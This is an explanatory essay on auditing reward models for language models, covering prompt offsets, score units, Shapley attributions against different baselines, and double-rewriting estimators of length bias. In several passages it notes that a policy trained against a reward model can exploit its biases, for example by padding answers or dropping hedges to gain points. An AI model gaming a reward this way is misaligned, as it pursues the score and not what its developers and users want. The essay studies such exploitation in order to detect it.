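# Explaining Reward Model Scores Relative to a Reference Set of Responses

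## What a reward model score says and what it leaves open

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and it is trained so that the responses people prefer get higher numbers. Developers of language models use it as a substitute for human judgement because they cannot ask people to rate every answer a chatbot writes during training. Instead, they collect a limited set of human choices, train a reward model on them, and use the model to score other answers. The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a changed last layer, and nobody can tell why an answer got its score just by inspecting it. Auditors try to find out by estimating how much of a score, or of a difference between scores, is due to each feature of the response, such as its length or its use of lists. A statement of these amounts is called an attribution. Every attribution compares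 the response with other responses, called its reference set, and a different reference set can give a different result because of how reward models learn.

### From pairs of answers to a number

A reward model is trained on choices between two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which is correct, about thirty words longer than the other, and hedged, but the label does not record which of these qualities affected the choice.

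Most later work follows the method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, added a layer that outputs a single number to a language model that could already write such summaries, and trained the model to predict which summary the person had picked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, extended the method to general requests. Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a comparison, so a ranking of nine gave 36. These comparisons are noisy, as the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose rankings they had not been trained on.

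To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and a 95% chance if it leads by three. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. This expression depends only on the difference between the two scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

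### Why a score of 3.2 means nothing alone

Suppose someone adds a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt. Call this constant the prompt offset, $b(x)$. It cancels in two lines:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x)$$

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + b(x) - r(x,y_2) - b(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The two reward models $r$ and $r'$ predict the same preferences, have the same training loss and rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should evaluate such a model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, calibration and downstream effects, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

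The training report *Rufus-Air* (2026) shows how much score levels can vary in practice. Its developers ran one openly released reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on three public datasets of preference pairs.

| Collection | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
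| HH-RLHF | -4.23 | -8.41 | 4.18 |

A response with a score of 3.2 would fall far below the average rejected response in the first collection, near the average rejected response in the second, and more than seven points above the average *chosen* response in the third. The gap between the chosen and rejected averages varies much less across collections than the averages themselves. Some of the difference in averages may reflect quality, since the Arena responses run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the HH-RLHF responses average fewer than 80, and the Arena responses may well be better answers. But we can't distinguish a difference in quality from a difference in offset using the scores alone.

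Developers can choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with answers its labellers had written. On such a scale, a score of 3.2 means that the response scored 3.2 points above the average human-written one. But this is already a comparison with a reference set, and because the shift subtracts the same constant for every prompt, it doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

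### What people do with the scores

Whether the offset matters depends on the use. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the policy close to the starting policy, the model from which this training begins. The best policy under this arrangement gives each response a probability

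$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

An offset multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and normalizing the probabilities to sum to one cancels that factor. Some training methods remove the offset earlier. The group-relative methods in *Rufus-Air* sample 16 or more responses to a prompt and reward each one based on how it compares with the rest of its group.

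Small design choices can make the offset matter again. In its last training stage, *Rufus-Air* adds a length penalty that lowers the score of an over-long response only if its raw score is positive. Which over-long responses are penalized therefore depends on the position of zero, which the reward model's training did not fix.

Best-of-N does not require training the policy. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the method as drawing N responses to a prompt, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. Every candidate answers the same prompt, so again the offset does not affect the choice.

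Data filtering is different because a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring share for training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that an offset can then change which responses the developer keeps. If two responses to prompt A score 5 and 4, two responses to prompt B score 2 and 1, and the developer keeps the top two, both come from A. Adding 3.5 to every score under B changes no ranking within either prompt, but the developer now keeps one response from B, at 5.5, and one from A, at 5.

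### Points are not a common unit

Scores from two reward models are also hard to compare because a point may not mean the same thing in each. In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula makes a point a one-unit change in the log odds that a response is preferred. But some developers train on ratings or add other terms to the loss, and their models' scores come out on very different scales.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 reward models and examined five closely. One of their tests swaps male and female pronouns in sentences about people in 60 occupations and measures how much the score changes. The average absolute change per occupation was 26.975 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute this gap of four orders of magnitude to the models' different units. They also counted which version of each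 sentence scored higher, which doesn't depend on the units. Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65% of pairs, and ArmoRM-8B did so in about 51%.

Counting treats a tiny margin the same as a huge one. An auditor can instead divide the change in score by the spread of each model's scores, but then has to specify which responses the spread is calculated over, which is also a choice of reference set.

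Units also matter within a single training run. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength $\beta$ by $c$. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

### Four features

The South African example showed that one human choice can have several explanations. A reward model has to infer the reasons for thousands of such choices, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that this often leads them to rely on length, formatting patterns or style. Four features come up repeatedly in audits.

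- Length is the number of words or tokens in a response. Asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response gives 100 °C, and another gives the same figure followed by three sentences on the history of the Celsius scale.
- Formatting is the visual arrangement of the text: the same five packing tips can come as a plain paragraph or as a bulleted list with bold headings.
- Hedging is wording that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, like GPT-4's "as of my last update".
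- Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. A user writes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, and the response congratulates them on getting it right.

A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with one of these features is not necessarily biased. A hard question may need a long answer, and a doubtful claim deserves a hedge. The model is biased when it consistently favors a feature that people, or some stated standard, would not reward. *BiasScope* (2026) studies LLM judges, which are language models asked to rate a response or choose the better of two. Its definition of formatting bias includes such a standard: a judge prefers text whose format fits its expectations even when the content is functionally identical.

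### Six things to compare a response with

Suppose the hedged answer about Ramaphosa scores 3.2. To work out what the hedging contributed, an auditor needs something to compare it with. Methods that divide a score among many features at once, such as Shapley values, also need a baseline to represent the absence of a feature. Auditors use six main kinds of comparison, each to answer a different question.

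The auditor labels every response in a dataset as hedged or unhedged and takes the difference between the two groups' average scores. This shows whether hedged responses in the dataset score higher, but not why. The cause may be another feature, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) warn in *RATE*. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that ignores sentiment can still appear to penalise negativity. For a feature that comes in degrees, such as length, the auditor can fit a straight line from the feature to the score. Lamparth and colleagues stress that the slope depends on the list of features and the dataset as well as the reward model. Prompt offsets can also change the slope, because if long answers cluster on prompts with high offsets, the offsets make length appear to raise the score.

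Rewritten pairs address a narrower question: how much would the score change if the hedging changed and nothing else did? A language model deletes the caveats from the Ramaphosa answer, and the auditor scores both versions. Averaged over many responses, this estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the feature. Reber and colleagues add that the starting point matters, because taking hedges out of hedged responses and putting them into unhedged ones can give different averages. The method also depends on clean rewriting. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos along the way, whatever feature they had asked it to change.

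The auditor can also collect other answers to the same prompt, usually by sampling them from a language model. The auditor can then check whether this answer scores higher than the usual answer to the prompt, and whether the hedged answers in the sample score higher than the rest. The prompt offset cancels in both comparisons, but what counts as usual depends on the model that generated the sample. Some auditors also subtract the sample's average from the score, which has its own side effects.

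Sometimes the auditor asks why a response beat one particular rival. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for individual pairs of responses like this, then looks for patterns across them. The explanation depends heavily on which rival is chosen. The Ramaphosa answer stands out for being correct when the rival is "Jacob Zuma", but if the rival is a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa", both are correct and the remaining differences are the answer's hedging and extra length.

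None of these comparisons shows whether the reward model is *wrong* to value a feature. To judge that, auditors compare the model with human preferences, asking, for instance, whether it rewards hedging more than people do. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did this for LLM judges, comparing the verdicts of three language models with those of human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs. But human preferences can also be biased. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes the training of a commercial chatbot, lists a human inclination towards longer, well-structured responses among the biases in its preference data. A reward model could therefore match its annotators exactly and still have what the developers consider a length bias. The result can also depend on which people the auditor asks, since labellers agree on only about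 three comparisons in four.

In the last comparison, the auditor trains a policy against the reward model, or selects its outputs with best-of-N, and compares the results with what the policy wrote before to see how optimising for the score changes hedging. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the prompts and responses used to measure a bias, from the policy distribution, the prompts and responses that arise under optimisation. During training, a policy can move towards kinds of response that were rare or missing in the audit data, and the same reward model may score hedging quite differently there.

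## How the choice of baseline changes an attribution

When an attribution for a real reward model looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the model or the baseline. The three reward functions below are invented and fit on one line each, so we know exactly what earns points and can check the attributions by hand. Each function reproduces a problem that auditors of real models run into. Most of the calculations use Shapley values.

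### The Shapley value and the absent feature

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to share out what a group earns together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when she joins, taken over the groups she might join. For a reward model, the features take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. Write $N$ for the set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then gets

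$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. With two features there are two possible orderings, so the Shapley value is the average of two differences.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions. The shares must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Interchangeable features must get equal shares. A feature that never changes $v$ must get nothing. And if $v$ is the sum of two other such functions, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares under those two.

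An employee can stay at home, but a response can't do without a length. To compute $v(S)$, an auditor has to put something in the place of the absent features. Let $a$ stand for the features of the explained response and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. The simplest option is to copy the absent features from one baseline response $b$:

$$v(S) = r(a_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

The interventional version (some papers call it marginal) draws responses $B$ from a reference distribution, copies the absent features from each, and averages the scores. It ignores whether the copied features normally occur with the ones it keeps:

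$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(a_S, B_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional version averages only over reference responses that already share the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(B) \mid B_S = a_S\big].$$

The prompt offset cancels in all three as long as the reference responses answer the same prompt.

### Length and formatting that reinforce each other

Let $L$, $F$ and $H$ be 1 for a long, formatted or hedged answer and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be

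$$r = 2L + F + 2LF - 3H.$$

The reward model adds 2 points if an answer is long, 1 if it is formatted, and 2 more if it is both. It subtracts 3 points if the answer hedges. The answer being explained is long, formatted and unhedged, so it scores 5.

One possible baseline is a short, plain, unhedged answer that scores 0. Adding length first raises the score to 2, while adding it after formatting raises the score from 1 to 5. The attribution to length is the average of these two increases, 2 and 4, which is 3. Formatting raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its attribution is 2. Other baselines give different attributions.

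| Baseline | Its score | Length | Formatting | Absence of a hedge | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, plain, unhedged | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Long, plain, unhedged | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Short, plain, hedged | -3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Even mix of the two unhedged answers | 1 on average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

The attribution to length drops from 3 to 0 when the baseline is long, because the two answers then have the same length. But the attribution to formatting also changes, from 2 to 3, even though both baselines are equally plain.

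Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, account for such shifts with functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). This statistical technique splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each combination of features. All of these pieces depend on the reference point or distribution. With baseline values $b_L$ and $b_F$, their formulas give length a main effect of $(L-b_L)(2+2b_F)$ here, and length and formatting an interaction effect of $2(L-b_L)(F-b_F)$. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, a study of the most widely used method for computing Shapley attributions, show that a feature gets its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For length, that is the main effect plus half the interaction:

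$$\phi_L = (L-b_L)(2+2b_F) + (L-b_L)(F-b_F) = (L-b_L)(2+F+b_F).$$

The baseline's length determines whether length gets any credit, and the baseline's formatting determines how much. With a short but formatted answer as the baseline, length would get 4. In a function without interactions, only the difference from the baseline matters, which can also mislead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a variable may look important simply because its value differs most from the baseline.

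Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that an interventional attribution is the average of the attributions against each single reference, weighted by how often that reference occurs. The last row of the table follows from this result. Length gets 3 against one answer and 0 against the other, so its average is 1.5.

In this example, some baselines hide features that a policy could exploit. A policy that writes short answers can gain 2 points by making them longer, or 4 if they are already formatted, but an attribution against a long baseline gives length no credit. The hedging penalty is even easier to miss. It is the largest coefficient in the function, but it appears in only one row because the other baselines are as unhedged as the answer being explained. A policy that hedges everything can gain 3 points per answer by dropping the caveats, and an auditor who uses only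 unhedged references would miss this.

### Features that occur together

In the next example, the function is the same, but half of the reference answers are short and plain and the other half are long and formatted. All of them are unhedged. The three ways of filling in absent features no longer give the same results.

| Filling in absent features | Length | Formatting | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
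| From one baseline with the average features | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Interventional | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The average baseline is half long and half formatted, which no answer labelled this way can be. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to average baselines in data about people, because the average of a gender variable is a value that never occurs in the data. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the average baseline gives the same result as the interventional approach if the function is linear. The results also match for products of features, like $LF$ here, if the features are independent. In this example, the function is not linear and the features are not independent in the reference set.

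The interventional calculation needs scores for a long plain answer and a short formatted one, and the reference set contains neither. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that this means evaluating the function where data are sparse or missing. A real reward model may give erratic scores there. The conditional calculation avoids such answers. In this set, knowing that an answer is long also means knowing that it is formatted, so the calculation splits the credit equally between the two features, even though the function gives more weight to length.

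Conditional attributions can even credit a feature that does nothing. Suppose that

$$r = 4 \times \text{correct},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that 80% of long answers and 30% of short ones are correct. Long answers then average 3.2 points and short ones 1.2. An auditor who compares the two groups finds a length gap of 2.0 points, although length does not appear in the function and padding an answer would not change its score.

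If half of the reference answers are long, the overall average score is 2.2. A long, correct answer scores 4, which leaves 1.8 points to divide. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for length and 1.8 for correctness. In the conditional version, learning that the answer is long raises the expected score from 2.2 to 3.2, a gain of 1.0, but adds nothing if we already know that the answer is correct. Length gets the average of these two gains, 0.5, and correctness gets the remaining 1.3. For a short, correct answer, the conditional values are -0.5 for length and 2.3 for correctness.

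Merrick and Taly show how misleading this can be with a toy example in which a model recommends applicants for jobs at a moving company. The model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gave sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, because everyone in the applicant pool who lifts well is male. Someone checking for discrimination would conclude that the model weighs both equally. The interventional version gave sex 0.10 and lifting ability zero. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) found the same problem on medical data. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten variables, but conditional attributions still gave credit to the other seven.

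Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend the conditional version for finding out what information a model's output depends on. Because it spreads credit across correlated features, it can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through a proxy. They recommend the interventional version for finding out what the function itself does.

The second job matters more for predicting exploitation. The 2.0-point gap exaggerates what a policy could gain, since padding answers does not raise their scores. Answers may still get longer, because correct answers are more often long. If a developer kept only the answers with the top score, the share of long ones would rise from 50% to about 73%. The developer could mistake this rise for a length bias that the reward model does not have. The unusual combinations in interventional calculations are not always a drawback, since a policy may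 start to write long plain answers during training even if the reference set had none.

### A reward that peaks at 300 tokens

The last function has a single feature. Let $n$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of tokens, and let

$$r = -(n-3)^2.$$

The score rises with response length up to 300 tokens, then falls. If an auditor fits a straight line to predict score from length, the line depends on the lengths in the reference set.

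| Reference lengths, in tokens | Scores | Fitted slope per 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 200, 300 | -4, -1, 0 | +2 |
| 200, 300, 400 | -1, 0, -1 | 0 |
| 300, 400, 500 | 0, -1, -4 | -2 |

To see where these slopes come from, write the function around the average reference length $m$:

$$-(n-3)^2 = -(n-m)^2 + 2(3-m)(n-m) - (m-3)^2.$$

When the lengths lie symmetrically around $m$, neither the squared term nor the constant last term affects the line's slope, which is $2(3-m)$. The slope therefore depends on where the auditor's answers lie on the curve.

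Three auditors could all fit their lines correctly, yet one would report a bias towards length, one no bias, and one a bias towards brevity. The auditor with the zero slope misses the most, since a policy that writes 100-token answers could gain 4 points by extending them to 300 tokens. The auditor with the slope of -2 misses the same gain and might even conclude that longer answers always score lower. The auditor with the slope of +2 finds the gain, but anyone who extends that line beyond the lengths in the data would predict that going from 300 to 500 tokens adds 4 points, when it actually subtracts 4.

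Shapley values don't avoid the problem. A 400-token answer scores -1. Against a 100-token answer, which scores -4, its length gets 3 points, and against a 300-token answer, which scores 0, its length gets -1. With one 100-token reference and three 300-token references, the average attribution to length is zero, though length matters in every comparison. Merrick and Taly found this kind of cancellation in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3. But it got the largest attribution of any feature, positive or negative, in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references. They recommend checking the spread of the single-reference attributions before relying on their average.

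Using too few references also makes the estimated average imprecise. With 100 randomly chosen references, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to the hour of the day ran from -36 to 15. With the full test set, it narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Adding references does not undo the cancellation, however.

### Why the uniqueness proof does not pick a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi explain why Shapley's proof, the usual reason for preferring his rule, does not guarantee one right answer. The proof takes $v$ as given, and its four conditions constrain only how a method divides whichever $v$ the auditor has chosen. In the correctness example, length never changes $r$ but does change the conditional $v$, so giving length 0.5 points breaks none of Shapley's conditions.

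They then restate the conditions in terms of the model itself, so a feature that the model does not use must get zero attribution. They add other requirements, for example that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution. They prove that the single-baseline Shapley value is the only method that meets all these conditions. But the proof takes the baseline as given, so an auditor still has to choose one.

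Herren and colleagues calculated the effect of this choice for a simple linear function, $-2X_1 + 1.5X_2 + 0.5X_3$, at the point where all three variables equal 1. With independent reference values centred on zero, the attributions were -2.00, 1.50 and 0.50, the same as the coefficients. With strongly correlated reference values and conditional averaging, they were -0.39, -0.03 and 0.41, so the variable with a coefficient of 1.5 appeared to have a very small negative effect. With reference values clustered around the point being explained, all three attributions were zero. An auditor who compares a response with near-copies of itself should likewise expect attributions close to zero.

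Herren and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer to which Shapley values to use, because the baseline distribution is part of the quantity that the method estimates. Two auditors with different reference distributions are estimating different quantities, and more data or computing power would not make their results agree.

### Is the dependence a fault?

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes a software package for explaining models, lists this dependence on the baseline as a disadvantage, because every attribution compares a feature with background data and not with the feature's true absence. Its example is a function that adds up its inputs. With a background of zeros, each input's attribution equals its own value. With 100 background points drawn at random between 0 and 10, the attribution for an input of 3 would fall from 3 to about -2. Zero clearly means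 absence in a sum, but the paper argues that for most real models we don't know which value represents absence.

Chen and colleagues add that a neutral baseline may not exist. They describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its output for one man against a baseline of zeros. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and -10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model and the man are the same.

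Faithfulness tests may not settle which baseline gives the most faithful explanation, because the tests use baselines too. A common test deletes features in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the output changes, but each deleted feature must be replaced with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests depends heavily on the replacement. In *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks for physics problems, two baselines gave very different attributions for the same input but nearly the same faithfulness scores.

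Others argue that these differences are to be expected, because the baseline is part of the question. Merrick and Taly draw on psychology, where several researchers argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a more normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A- rather than with every essay submitted. They applied the same idea to a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had attributions of 0.00 each when the baseline was all applications, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applications only. The applicant would presumably care more about the second set of numbers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is critical of the method, but it also discusses ways to read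 Shapley values as contrasts of this kind.

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explain a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Sundararajan and Najmi call the freedom to choose a baseline useful because an auditor can give the baseline the same value as the explained case for any feature the person cannot change. They concede that this freedom also makes the explanation harder to interpret.

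In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count baseline dependence as a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline, or when they present an attribution as the single correct one even though it depends on a choice they made. Otherwise, they write, it is "the correct behaviour". By this test, "length contributed 3 points" is a faulty report of the first example because it leaves out the baseline. A sound report would be "length contributed 3 of the 5 points by which this answer beats a short, plain, unhedged one".

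This second view seems right about the arithmetic. Every row in the tables above is a true statement about its function, and no single row is the correct one. But a baseline can be a bad choice even when it is stated. Merrick and Taly tested a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, using references drawn uniformly from the whole range of each variable. Capital gains received nearly all of the attribution (-0.79), even though they were zero for the person in question and for more than 90% of the people in the dataset. This happened because uniform sampling had filled the reference set with people who had capital gains. Naming the distribution in a footnote would have been honest, but it would not have made the result more useful.

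Readers may also fail to take the stated baseline into account. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with explanations from eight versions of the Shapley value or with no explanation. Across 3,735 reviews, no version made decisions more accurate, but the explanations made the reviewers more confident. The experiment did not vary how the baseline was described, so a clearer description might have helped. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a hurried reader will notice which baseline an attribution uses.

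The relevant baseline for a reward model often depends on the policy that will be trained with it. If that policy writes short, plain answers, a developer who wants to know how training will change them should use short, plain answers as the baseline. Against a baseline of long answers, a similarly long response would correctly get an attribution of zero for length, but the developer would not learn how many points the policy could gain by writing more.

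## Length measured on a labelled dataset and on rewritten pairs

Auditors of a real reward model have no formula to read, so they often start with the simplest comparison: the average score of the long responses in a labelled dataset minus the average score of the short ones. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator. With $w_i = 1$ for a long response, $w_i = 0$ for a short one, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ responses in the two groups, it is

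$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i).$$

As in the correctness example, the measured effect of length includes the effects of any other differences between long and short responses. More data does not help, because the larger sample contains the same differences.

Reber and colleagues presented their alternative, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. RATE uses rewritten pairs. Based on the results, they suspect that much of the length bias auditors had found in reward models came from the evaluation data.

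### The effect on long answers and the effect on short ones

RATE estimates the average gap in score between the long version $Y(1)$ of a response and its otherwise identical short version $Y(0)$, which statisticians call the average treatment effect (ATE). An auditor can also take the average over one group at a time:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big]$$

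The ATT (the effect "on the treated") is the number of points the long responses would lose if they were short. The ATU (the effect "on the untreated") is the number of points the short responses would gain if they were long. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group.

The invented function $r = 2L + F + 2LF - 3H$ from the previous section shows how much the two measurements can differ. Length adds 2 points to a plain answer's score and 4 to a formatted one's. Suppose no answer hedges, half the answers are long, and 80% of the long answers but 20% of the short ones are formatted.

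| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT (long answers) | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 | 3.6 |
| ATU (short answers) | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 | 2.4 |
| ATE (all answers) | 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Naive estimator | 4.4 − 0.2 | 4.2 |

The ATT and the ATU differ because the ATT averages over the long answers and the ATU over the short ones. The ATU is more useful to a developer whose policy writes short, mostly plain answers, since it gives the average gain from lengthening them. Someone who wants to know how much reward a verbose policy would lose under a brevity instruction needs the ATT. Reber and colleagues point out that human preferences are often asymmetric too.

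The naive figure of 4.2 is larger than any of the treatment effects. It equals the ATT plus the gap that would remain between the two groups if every answer were short:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} \approx \text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]\Big)$$

Here the bracketed term is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the long group scores 0.6 points higher because more of its answers are formatted. In a real dataset, nobody knows the size of this term or even its sign.

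### Rewriting twice

A single rewrite to the opposite length does not isolate the effect of length, because the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, tidies layout, removes stray HTML tags and writes in a slightly formal tone, whatever the instruction. If it turns an untidy short answer into a polished long one, the change in score reflects the polish as well as the length.

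Their solution is to rewrite every response a second time. For length, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The auditor labels each response long or short.
2. GPT-4o rewrites it to the opposite length, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result back to the original length, with the same instruction.
4. The auditor scores the two rewrites and subtracts the short one's score from the long one's. The original response plays no part in the comparison.
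5. The average over responses that started long estimates the ATT, and the average over those that started short estimates the ATU.

GPT-4o has now rewritten both versions, so both have the polish it adds. They also answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

One printed sample shows how much the second rewrite can matter. The prompt, from a dataset of Reddit explanations called ELI5, asks why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original answer has about 70 words and scored 0.113 on ArmoRM, a reward model whose scores mostly fall in a narrow range around 0.1. The longer rewrite has about 115 words and scored 0.127, so with a single rewrite, length appears to add 0.013. But when GPT-4o shortened the long version to about 55 words, the result scored 0.138. Measured between the two rewrites, length lowers the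 score by 0.011.

The paper also lists the scores of eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four long and four short. The average effect of length in these eight is easy to compute with either method.

| Starting answers | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four short answers | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long answers | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate length bias, but they show why the methods give different results. The short answers gained 0.025 points on average after GPT-4o lengthened them and then shortened them again. With a single rewrite, the auditor would have attributed that gain to length.

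### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, double rewriting gives the right answer on average. Here $w$ stands for the feature under study, $z$ for the properties that rewriting does not change, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for those it may change, such as typos and tone.

The first assumption is that the reward is additive in the side effects:

$$r = g(x,w,z) + h(x,\xi).$$

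The second is that each rewrite draws its side effects from the same distribution, whichever direction it goes in. Call the side effects of the long rewrite $\xi'$ and those of the short rewrite $\xi''$. The expected difference between their scores is

$$g(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi')] - g(x,0,z) - \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi'')] = g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z),$$

because the two expectations are equal. What remains is the effect of the feature. With a single rewrite of a short response, one of the two terms would be $h(x,\xi)$ for the original text, and the difference between the original's quirks and GPT-4o's would stay in the estimate.

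Additivity fails if the value of a side effect depends on the feature. Suppose the same invented function scores a dataset of plain answers, and the rewriter adds formatting to every answer. The true effect of length on the plain answers is 2 points. The long rewrite scores 5 and the short rewrite scores 1, so double rewriting gives an effect of 4. The formatting does not cancel because it adds 3 points to the long rewrite and only 1 to the short one. The result is correct for formatted answers, so rewriting has in effect changed the auditor's reference population from plain answers to formatted ones.

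The stretching answer shows how the direction assumption can fail. The Reddit original contained a leftover placeholder for a web link, which GPT-4o kept when lengthening the answer and dropped when shortening it again. If ArmoRM gives lower scores to answers with such leftovers, the placeholder caused part of the 0.011-point drop attributed to length. One such case doesn't matter if these differences cancel out over thousands of answers, but the estimated effect of length would be distorted if GPT-4o regularly cleaned up more when shortening answers than when lengthening them.

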